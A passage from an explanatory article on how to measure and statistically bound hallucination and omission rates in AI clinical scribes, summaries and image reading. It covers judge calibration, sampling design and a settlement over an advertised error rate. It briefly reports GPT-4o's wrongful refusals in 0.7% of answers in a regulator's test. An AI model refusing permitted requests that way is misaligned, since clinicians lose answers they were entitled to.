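Nearly half the flags are false alarms. If the specificity is 94% instead of 97%, the top of the fraction is 0.06 + 0.94 − 1 = 0, so the scribe's estimated error rate falls from 1 note in 26 to zero, and every flag could be a false alarm.

Measuring specificity that precisely takes a large sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 96.8%). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 91% to 99%, so a scribe company with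 a sample of that size could not tell 97% from 94%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs. Suppose the 6% comes from 1,000 notes, and clinicians have labelled another 50 notes with errors and 200 without. The formula gives a 95% interval from 0% to about 7.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. With 1,000 labelled notes without errors instead of 200, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 6.6%. When errors are rare, clinicians should spend most of their time labelling notes without errors, because a small mistake in the estimated false-alarm rate has a large effect on the result.

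Finding 50 notes with errors is also difficult. If 3.9% of notes contain errors, clinicians would have to read nearly 1,300 random notes. They could read only the notes that the judge flagged, but that would hide the errors it missed and make its sensitivity look too high. Planting errors in notes would be easier, but planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

If clinicians must read so many notes anyway, they could count the errors themselves. In this example, a direct count in 250 random notes would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, smaller than the corrected judge's margin with 250 labelled notes. Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge helps, assuming that it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than a direct count only when the true rate is between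 about 17% and 83%. If both are 97%, the range is about 3.4% to 96.6%. In one of their tests, on people's preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to beat a direct count.

This is a serious limitation for medical validation, where the errors that matter most should be rare. But a company can combine the two sources instead of choosing between them. One method, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the clinicians' count and uses the judge to adjust it:

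estimate = clinicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all notes − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose clinicians find errors in 4.4% of 250 random notes. The judge flags 6.8% of the same notes but only 6% of all notes, so the sample probably contains slightly more errors than usual. If λ, the weight given to the judge, is 0.5, the estimate falls to 4.0%. That weight is close to the best choice for this judge, and it reduces the margin of error from 2.4 to about 1.9 percentage points. Without the judge, clinicians would have to read about 160 more notes to get the same reduction.

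*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a company can in principle reuse a judge's sensitivity and specificity for another product, if the judge is equally accurate on both. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs new labels for each product. Lee and colleagues also show that it gives biased results if the error rate differs between the labelled notes and the notes under test. For a final validation, the safest choice is probably to label a random sample of the notes under test and use prediction-powered inference.

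The older correction also becomes unstable when a judge is poor. The yes-or-no omission judge in the first row of Fox and colleagues' results had a sensitivity of 42.3% and a specificity of 67.9%, so the denominator is only 0.10. An error of one percentage point in the specificity would change the estimated omission rate by up to ten points. A company therefore needs separate calibration figures for hallucinations and omissions. The clinicians' review standard also matters, because the correction can only estimate the rate those clinicians would have found.

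## Error rates found in particular medical tasks

Physicians in one pilot reported made-up content in 2% of AI-written hospital summaries, while radiologists in another study found hallucinations in 74% of AI readings of medical images. Part of that gap comes from differences in task difficulty, model quality, the unit counted and the review standard. Few hospitals would now choose a product built on a model from 2023 or 2024, so results for those models are mostly of historical interest, but they include some of the most careful comparisons with doctors.

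### Emergency department summaries

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 randomly chosen adult visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out relevant clinical information and 10% contained an inaccuracy. A third had no errors.

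The errors averaged 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or more. The low average is only partly reassuring, because it can include a few serious errors among many trivial ones. At three serious errors per 100 visits, the drafts for a department that sees 200 patients a day would contain six serious errors a day before anyone corrected them.

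Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, the section with instructions for the next clinician. Omissions were mostly in the physical examination and the history of the patient's complaint. A reviewer with little time could therefore check the plan for false statements and the other two sections for omissions.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer trial of AI drafts in routine use. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive discharge papers based on standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The 58 AI drafts in the analysis contained 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations, an average of 0.76 errors per draft. Wrong expansions are easy to overlook because they can look natural in a medical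 document. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records from the two groups as seriously consequential. But doctors had already reviewed the AI drafts, so this result does not show how dangerous the drafts were before review.

### Hospital discharge summaries

A discharge summary is harder to write than an emergency summary because it covers several days and draws on notes by many authors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and physicians for the same 100 hospital stays. Doctors checked each summary against the notes from the stay without knowing who had written it.

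| Errors per summary | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Most of the model's extra errors were omissions. The physicians had slightly more hallucinations, though chance could explain that difference. Physicians may also have included true details they knew about the patient, which reviewers who had only the notes would count as hallucinations.

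The study counts inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, but under the broader definition, any false or unsupported output is a hallucination, including a plausible wrong dose. Adding the rows for hallucinations and inaccuracies gives 1.16 per summary for the model and 0.96 for the physicians. The model did slightly worse than the physicians on false statements and much worse on omissions.

The average potential harm of an error was almost the same for the model and the physicians, at about 1.35 out of 7. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm. Ten of these eleven errors were omissions. The sample probably makes the model look better than it is, because it included only stays of three to six days and excluded patients whose notes were too long for an earlier version of GPT-4 to read at once.

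In a more recent pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians received an AI-drafted summary for each of their patients every morning for 10 weeks from August 2025, according to Stanford University (2026). TechTarget identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries, and Epocrates reports that 25% had missing information, 20% had factual mistakes and 2% had made-up content.

Some of the omissions would have occurred even with a better model, because the information was missing from its input. The software wrote its drafts overnight, before the morning's events, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes it used. In other cases, the input included the information but the model did not identify it as important.

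Rehabilitation summaries at a hospital in Kyoto had a very different mix of errors. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) checked 11 AI-written summaries against the patients' records, using the error types from Asgari and colleagues' review. Nine of the 11 contained an error. There were 19 hallucinations and one omission. Ten of the hallucinations were major, including five of the six fabrications.

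The sample is too small for a precise rate. Nine of the 11 summaries were affected, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 95%. The two raters were the study's authors, and the supplier, Ubie, did not disclose which language model its service used. The raters worked through the statements in each summary, which is a better way to find hallucinations than omissions, so finding only one omission is weak evidence that the summaries were complete.

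### Summaries inside the record system

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York evaluated Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises a patient's notes inside the hospital's own record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes the evaluation, which covered 706 summaries from seven hospitals. The team built a detector that splits each summary into small statements and checks them. In 671 summaries containing 40,452 statements, it flagged 11.79% of the statements as hallucinations, or about 7 per summary.

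The team checked the detector against physicians' judgements on only five summaries, containing 295 statements. The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the statements and disagreed on about nine. If all nine were false alarms, the true hallucination rate would be closer to 9% of statements, and if all nine were missed hallucinations, it would be closer to 15%. Even this range holds only if the five summaries are representative of the other 671. The 11.79% figure also comes without severity grades, so the errors could be mostly trivial or include many dangerous ones.

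The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because a good summary of a long record should leave out many old and repetitive notes. But a tool that skips most of the record can easily miss something important, and the hallucination rate would not reveal it. When the team generated the summaries a second time, only 37.9% of the 385 pairs had the same meaning.

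### Reading images

General-purpose models often hallucinate when they interpret medical images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images between December 2024 and March 2025. Each was a single image that clearly showed the patient's confirmed problem. The team asked each model for the most likely diagnosis twice, once with the image alone and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint added. Two radiologists then checked the answers for invented findings and for mistakes about the type of scan or the body part.

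The models hallucinated in 74.4% of the 2,520 assessments and gave the correct diagnosis in only 17.3%. Gemini 2.0 had the lowest hallucination rate (51.7%) and Perplexity AI the highest (82.8%). Nearly all the hallucinations were invented findings. These are more dangerous than errors such as mistaking a knee for an elbow, because a doctor is less likely to notice them.

Giving the models information about the patient raised the share of correct diagnoses from 10.6% to 24.0%, and the hallucination count fell from 1,026 to 849 out of 1,260. But the models often explained their diagnosis using the symptoms rather than the image, so a correct diagnosis was weak evidence that a model had read the scan correctly.

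The radiologists also judged whether the finding that a model described would fit its diagnosis, whether or not the finding was there. Of the 1,260 answers with patient information, 885 described a finding that fitted the diagnosis and 849 contained a hallucination, so at least 474 (38%) did both. Gemini 2.0 hallucinated least, but its descriptions also fitted its diagnoses most often, in 95.6% of cases, so its errors may have been harder to catch than those of weaker models.

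These figures do not apply to specialised radiology products. A radiologist scrolls through a whole scan, but the team gave each model one image and asked for a diagnosis without offering "I can't tell" as an answer. The team did not grade severity or give radiologists the same test. For AI-drafted radiology reports, Ye and colleagues cite the RadFlag study, in which about 40% of the sentences from high-performing models may have contained hallucinations. That rate is per sentence, so it cannot be compared with the 74.4% figure, which is per assessment.

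### Comparisons with clinicians' own notes

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from the ambient scribe Suki with notes that specialists wrote for the same 97 visits. Two evaluators scored each note. According to Fox and colleagues, the evaluators recorded hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

Fox and colleagues object that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. The objection is reasonable because evaluators answered only yes or no and did not separate harmless inferences from false diagnoses. Unlike the doctors in the discharge study, the specialists who wrote these notes worked from recordings of other people's consultations, so private knowledge of the patients cannot explain the 20% rate. The gap of 11 percentage points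 between the physicians' notes and the scribe's is more informative than either rate, because the evaluators judged both on the same item. However, the figure comes from the scribe's vendor, and the clinicians who saw the patients might have written different notes.

Reddy and colleagues published a broader comparison in April 2026. According to UW Medicine, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. Epocrates reports that the gap was widest for a visit about back pain with background noise, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI scribes' notes scored 20.3.

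Hallucinations were not the main reason. AI notes scored 0.9 points lower on freedom from hallucination, which was among the smaller differences, according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a news report on the study. Sound quality probably mattered too, since some recordings included accents, background noise or speakers in masks (NEJM Clinician). The clinicians wrote better notes from the same recordings, but they were writing for a study, and a doctor at the end of a busy clinic might do worse.

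The small outpatient trial in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* had the opposite overall result. AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, mainly because the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. Clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy (4.83 against 4.67 out of 5). The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, so neither difference is strong evidence. The trial and Reddy and colleagues' study both used versions of the quality scale on which Walker's raters had barely agreed.

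AI-drafted summaries can contain more errors than physician-written ones even after doctors edit them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot in which junior doctors edited hospital summaries written by AI or by physicians. They changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts.

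In these comparisons, AI text was usually somewhat less accurate than clinicians' text, but clinicians' text was far from error-free. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' notes contain an average of at least one error and four omissions. Requiring AI notes to contain no errors would therefore set a stricter standard than hospitals now meet.

### Newer models

Testing old and new models on the same cases is the clearest way to tell whether error rates have fallen. In the emergency department study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5-turbo's. In Allaf and Ozcan's later comparison on orthodontic questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated less often than the older GPT-4o, but the two models' rates of clinical hallucinations were too close to tell apart.

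Comparisons between separate studies are much less reliable. Von der Stück and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4V invented or misread abnormalities in 46.8% of cases, and another in which its successor, GPT-4o, had a hallucination rate of 75%. The newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse, and the two teams probably used different cases and definitions.

With that warning, fabrication in written summaries seems to have become less common. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare* (2025), a systematic review, describes an early study in which 4 of 11 notes by ChatGPT contained made-up content. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.23 hallucinations per discharge summary, so at most 23% of its summaries contained at least one. In the Stanford pilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 2%. But the reviewers of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries were looking for errors,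 while Stanford's physicians gave feedback during their working day and may have missed some.

The evidence that omissions have decreased is weaker. The same systematic review cites a study in which GPT-4 made 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions, and no later study counts omissions similarly enough to show a trend. A quarter of the Stanford summaries lacked information, partly because the software could not access it, so reducing omissions depends on access to the record as well as on the model.

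Newer models have improved at image-reading exams. Von der Stück and colleagues cite a radiology board examination on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.0%, against 72.9% for the average human candidate. But exam scores are a poor guide to hallucination rates. GPT-4o scored 59% on a different set of image-based board questions but correctly diagnosed only 23.3% of cases in von der Stück and colleagues' own test.

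Products can also lag behind the best models, so lower error rates in those models do not guarantee lower rates in the products hospitals buy. The three commercial scribes in Fox and colleagues' audit still made errors in 31% of their notes in the summer of 2026. A hospital may prefer a smaller model that runs on its own computers, as in the paediatric trial, or may not know which model it is using, as in Kyoto.

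### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The main results appear below in the units the researchers used. Years are publication years, and a dash marks a rate with no severity figure.

| Task and model | Sample | False or unsupported content | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency summaries, GPT-4 (2025) | 100 visits | Hallucinations in 42% of summaries, inaccuracies in 10% | Mean harm 0.57 out of 7 |
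| Paediatric emergency papers, open-weight model (2026) | 58 drafts | 0.76 errors per draft | No serious discrepancy after review |
| Discharge summaries, GPT-4 Turbo (2025) | 100 stays | 1.16 hallucinations and inaccuracies per summary | Mean harm about 1.35 out of 7 per error, omissions included |
| Discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2026) | 100 summaries | Made-up content in 2%, factual mistakes in 20% | — |
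| Rehabilitation summaries, undisclosed model (2026) | 11 summaries | 1.7 hallucinations per summary | 10 of 19 major |
| Record summaries, Epic IP Insights (2026) | 671 summaries | 11.79% of statements | — |
| Specialist and primary care notes, Suki (2025) | 97 visits | Hallucinations in 31% of notes (physicians: 20%) | — |
| Image reading, seven models (2026) | 180 images | Hallucinations in 74.4% of assessments | — |

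Epic's 11.79% is a share of statements, while GPT-4's 42% is a share of summaries, so the two can't be compared directly. If each of the 60 statements in an average Epic summary had an independent 11.79% chance of being flagged, more than 99.9% of summaries would contain at least one flag. If flags clustered in certain summaries, that figure would be lower, but probably not below 42%. A higher share of flagged summaries would not necessarily make the Epic tool worse, because software checked every small statement in its summaries, while people reviewed GPT-4's and may have ignored trivial discrepancies.

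The tasks also differ in what counts as an error. A reviewer can check a summary against the notes, but only a radiologist can decide whether a shadow on an image is real. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing the error rates of systems that answer questions with those of systems that write summaries or report on scans. The potential for harm also varies. Most of the errors in the emergency summaries were minor, but about half of the hallucinations in the rehabilitation summaries were major, although the two teams defined severity differently.

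Studies can report similar error rates when they count errors in the same way. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of the notes in their study. Taylor and colleagues, who had physicians assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, found omissions in 18% of notes. The similarity could still be a coincidence, since the products and reviewers were different.

These studies suggest four things a buyer can test: false entries in the plan, wrongly expanded abbreviations, results stored outside the notes, and events that happened after the software wrote its draft. A buyer will find a product's weaknesses faster with a test set that contains many examples of each than with a random one, but still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

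The studies also help a buyer question a supplier's figures. A supplier could truthfully report made-up content in 2% of its summaries, as in the Stanford pilot, even though another 20% had factual mistakes. The buyer should ask which category a wrong dose falls into, and how the hospital's own clinicians score when the same reviewers check their notes for the same patients. This comparison requires extra reviewing, but it is the only one here that would cover the buyer's own patients, staff and product.

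## How many test cases show that errors are rare

Suppose a hospital checks 100 of an AI scribe's notes and finds no major errors. The scribe could still make a major error in one note out of 50, because at that rate it would produce 100 notes with no major errors about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A test that finds no major errors puts an upper limit on the error rate, and the limit depends on how many notes the hospital checked.

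### The rule of three

If a scribe makes a major error in a share p of its notes, and the notes are independent of each other, the chance that n notes contain no major error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, find the limit by setting this chance to a small value, such as 5%, and solving for p:

upper confidence bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

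If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one error. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation, known as the rule of three, works well for samples of more than about 30.

Carter and Woolson had small drug trials in mind, where the limits on the true rate are loose. In their example, 7 patients receive a treatment meant to protect hearing during chemotherapy with cisplatin, and none loses hearing. The true rate of hearing loss could still be as high as 28%, even at the lower confidence level of 90%. This limit is useful only because up to 31% of patients would lose hearing without the treatment.

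The AI Airlock report records no hallucinations in 413 SmartGuideline answers in the first test, so the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. MHRA's earlier workshop report counted only 333 answers, which would raise this upper limit to 0.9%. Both counts include 35 refusals, which cannot contain a hallucination. Excluding them raises the limits to 0.8% and 1.0%, respectively.

SmartGuideline's second test found no hallucinations in 436 answers, which put the upper bound on its hallucination rate at 0.7%. The AI Airlock report gives SmartGuideline's hallucinations a likelihood score of 1 because none were observed. It gives a 2 to GPT-4o's wrongful refusals, which occurred in 0.7% of answers. The test could not rule out a similar rate for SmartGuideline's hallucinations, so the lower score is hard to justify. The report also gives these hallucinations the lowest severity score, although a false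 dose would be just as dangerous if it first appeared after the test.

The bound is a limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators' guidance uses the rule of three as an estimate, to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in trials. This can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

The rule also assumes that reviewers find every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before relying on a result of zero. If reviewers catch only 60% of major errors, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 1.2% for 413 answers.

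In small tests, one disputed case can change the result considerably. Stanford University reported no severe harm in its pilot of 100 AI-drafted summaries, a result compatible with severe harm from up to 3% of summaries. One physician thought that a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics. Independent reviewers saw no risk. The upper bound on the rate of moderate or worse harm is 4.7% if the physician was right and 3.0% if the reviewers were.

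### Intervals for tests that find errors

GPT-4o gave 6 major hallucinations in 80 answers, or 7.5%. The exact 95% binomial interval for the true rate is 2.8% to 15.6%. If the true rate were 2.8%, a test of 80 answers would produce 6 or more major hallucinations only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 15.6%, the test would produce 6 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

SmartGuideline's upper bound is well below 2.8%, so the test was good evidence that it hallucinated less than GPT-4o. The planners designed the study for that comparison. They expected rates of zero and about 5%, and calculated that 203 answers from each system would give them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But that sample would have been too small to show that SmartGuideline was safe, because even 203 answers without a hallucination would only have shown that its rate was below 1.5%.

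### An acceptance test that allows some errors

Suppose a hospital, after weighing their potential harm, decides to accept major errors in at most 1% of notes. The simplest test is to require 299 notes without a major error. But a scribe with a true major-error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time.

Drug researchers have the same problem. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had a liver problem, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in such a population even without the drug, so they added a comparison group.

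For a scribe, the hospital can allow a few errors and check more notes. If it checks n notes and passes the scribe when no more than c of them contain a major error, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up from k = 0 to k = c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k notes from n. The hospital then sets two conditions. A scribe with a true rate of 1% should pass no more than 5% of the time, which is what 95% confidence means here. A scribe with a true rate of 0.5% should pass at least 80% of the time, which is called 80% power. Meeting both takes about 2,000 notes. For example, the hospital could check 1,950 notes and allow up to 12 with a major error. The scribe's measured rate then has to be 0.62% or lower to show that its true rate is below 1%.

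Moving the cut-off reduces one risk and increases the other:

| Notes with a major error allowed, out of 1,950 | Chance that a bad scribe (1%) passes | Chance that a good scribe (0.5%) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3% | 64% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 39% |
| 12 | 4.8% | 18% |
| 14 | 12% | 7% |

Patients bear most of the risk that a bad scribe passes, while the company bears most of the risk that a good one fails. Patients also lose if a good scribe fails and its notes would have been better than the ones they get now. Only a larger sample reduces both risks. The company should set the cut-off before the test, as it does the definition of an error.

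The sample size depends on the scribe's true error rate. If that rate is 0.1%, a test of 473 notes that allows one error meets both conditions, but at 0.8% the test needs about 14,000 notes. A company therefore needs a small pilot to estimate this rate before planning the main test.

### Notes that resemble each other

These calculations treat every note as a separate piece of evidence. Several notes from one consultation, or from one doctor with an unusual way of speaking, tend to be right or wrong together. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

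design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of notes in each group, and the correlation measures how alike the notes in a group are. Dividing the total number of notes by the design effect gives the number of independent notes that would be equally informative. That number equals the total number of notes when the correlation is 0 and the number of groups when it is 1.

In Fox and colleagues' audit, the panel upheld 10.48% of 5,898 candidate errors. If the candidates were independent, the 95% interval would be 9.72% to 11.29%, but the reported interval is 8.9% to 12.1%, about twice as wide. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the design effect is about 4, and the 5,898 candidates give about as much precision as 1,400 independent ones.

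Serious errors may cluster more than trivial ones. Allaf and Ozcan asked five models the same 100 orthodontic questions and found a within-question correlation of 0.07 for any hallucination and 0.83 for clinical hallucinations. The design effects are 1.28 and 4.32, so the 500 answers give about as much information as 390 independent answers for any hallucination and 116 for clinical ones. Their interval for the clinical hallucination rate, 10.3% to 16.2%, is what 500 independent answers would give. With 116, it would be roughly 8% to 20%. The correlation of 0.83 is probably higher than it would be for clinical notes, because Allaf and Ozcan's coding rules largely confined clinical hallucinations to questions with an invented element.

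Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Suppose the hospital collects its 1,950 notes from 20 doctors, about 98 from each, and the correlation within a doctor's notes is 0.02. The design effect is 2.9, so the notes carry as much information as about 670 independent notes. More notes from the same doctors could never raise that number above 20/0.02 = 1,000, so the hospital needs notes from more doctors.

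Repeated runs of one input are the extreme case of test cases that are not independent. In the AI Airlock, AutoMedica ran 1,000 questions through SmartGuideline ten times each and compared the wording and meaning of the 10,000 responses. Most of the variation was in phrasing, and the two scores for similarity of meaning were 94% and 97%. This comparison is a reasonable way to measure consistency, although a change from 5 mg to 50 mg would barely affect the scores. The responses should not be counted as 10,000 test cases, however. If each question produced an error either every time or never, a clean result would put the error rate below 0.3% of questions, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent cases would support.

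### Small groups, repeated tests and unfamiliar cases

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group of patients. If 3% of the 1,950 notes are about children, that is only about 58 notes, and even if all 58 are free of major errors, the true rate for children could be 5%. To claim a rate below 1% for children, the company needs at least 299 notes about them, all free of major errors.

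A bad scribe can also pass if its maker keeps retesting it. If it has a 4.8% chance of passing each test, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests and a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. Checking the count repeatedly during a test and stopping as soon as it looks good also raises the chance of a false pass.

A company can allow for retests if it plans them. For instance, it could permit three attempts, each with 1,950 new notes and no more than 10 errors. A bad scribe would then pass at least one test only 4% of the time, and a good one 94% of the time. This plan could require up to 5,850 notes. The company should report every attempt, because a buyer who sees only the successful one can't work out these chances.

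If the company changes the scribe after a failed test, clean notes from the old version no longer count. The company also needs new recordings, because its developers may have fitted the changes to the old ones. Outsiders may not know when a scribe's version has changed. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number for any of their three scribes, and they collected 121 of their 565 notes about six weeks before the rest.

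A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for drawing it from the wrong cases. Fox and colleagues found errors in 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations, but in only 13.5% of those from scenarios that one author had written without knowing which traps the others contained. The second figure comes from only 37 notes, but the gap is large enough to show that a company could get a much better result by writing its own test cases. The best protection is to draw test cases at random from consultations in the clinics that will use the product.

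### Sampling the dangerous notes more heavily

The largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit concerned allergies and medicines. A random sample spends most of its reviewers' time on notes where such errors are less likely. In stratified sampling, testers divide the notes into groups called strata, draw a chosen number from each, and then weight the results by each stratum's share of all notes:

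overall rate = W₁ × r₁ + W₂ × r₂

where W is a stratum's share of all notes and r is its error rate. Suppose that 20% of consultations involve a new drug, a changed dose or an allergy, and that major errors occur in 2% of the notes for these and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.48%.

| | 1,000 notes at random | 500 from each stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about drugs or allergies | about 200 | 500 |
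| Expected errors in those notes | 4 | 10 |
| Expected errors in other notes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Margin of error for the overall rate | about 0.43 points | about 0.33 points |

The random sample would need nearly 1,700 notes to match the precision of the stratified one. The stratified sample also has enough drug and allergy notes for a separate acceptance criterion. Without the weights, the expected 10.5 errors in 1,000 notes would give an estimated overall rate of 1.05%, more than twice the true rate.

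Testers should assign notes to strata by what people said in the consultation, not by what the scribe wrote. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, testers who search the notes for drugs and allergies would put that note in the low-risk stratum, where reviewers would probably never see it.

### An advertised rate of less than 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company on 18 September 2024. According to the press release, at least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to the software. The Attorney General's investigation found the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products.

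Pieces denied wrongdoing and insisted that it had described its accuracy correctly, and the settlement included no financial penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. No court ruled on the figure, and the settlement does not establish the true rate.

If the rate is per summary, supporting such a claim under the rule of three would require reviewers to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At 10 minutes per summary, that would take one clinician 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work. If the true rate were half the advertised one, an acceptance test with 80% power would need about 1.9 million summaries.

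Fierce Healthcare reported that Pieces' software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to contain about 54 severe hallucinations at a rate of 1 per 100,000. These would be hard to find. A language model could grade millions of summaries, but even with a tiny false-alarm rate, it would flag far more sound summaries than ones with severe hallucinations.

The claim, as the release quotes it, also lacks a unit. If it meant 1 per 100,000 sentences, and a summary had 50 sentences, the rate would be about 1 in 2,000 summaries. Reviewers could then support it with about 6,000 clean summaries, or more if errors clustered. The rate depends just as much on what counts as "severe". In The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces explains that the rate relied on a severity-based risk classification, and that the industry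 had no standard classification for hallucinations in inpatient summaries.

The agreement addresses these gaps for five years. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), a law firm's summary, Pieces must either disclose the definition and method behind any accuracy figure it advertises or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. A buyer should still ask how many outputs reviewers checked, because a clear definition and a sound method cannot make up for a small sample.

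### What aircraft software shows about very low rates

Engineers faced this problem long before generative AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, where the accepted probability of failure may be one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets that limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

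Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the long wait. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But each remaining fault was rarer and took longer to find. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

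Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such extreme reliability. A short calculation shows how little a long clean record proves. Suppose that, before testing, every failure rate seems equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

∫ t × e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

where λ is the failure rate and the integral runs from zero to infinity. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand. Someone with good reasons to expect a low rate could be more confident, but those reasons would have to come from somewhere other than the test.

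*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But another part of the standard says that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

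A hospital often needs to show only a modest level of reliability. Showing that errors affect fewer than 1% of notes takes 299 notes without an error, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995, which a company can manage. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. A flight control system handles at least 10 inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up over a flight. If a system handled only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall from more than a million years to 1.3 years.

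A scribe resembles the slow system, since a doctor may need only 20 notes a day and a company's servers can produce thousands. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This checking is a minor part of testing flight software but most of the work of testing clinical notes. Showing an error rate of 1 in 100,000 notes is therefore nearly as impractical as showing the aircraft figures, even though computers could generate the notes in days.

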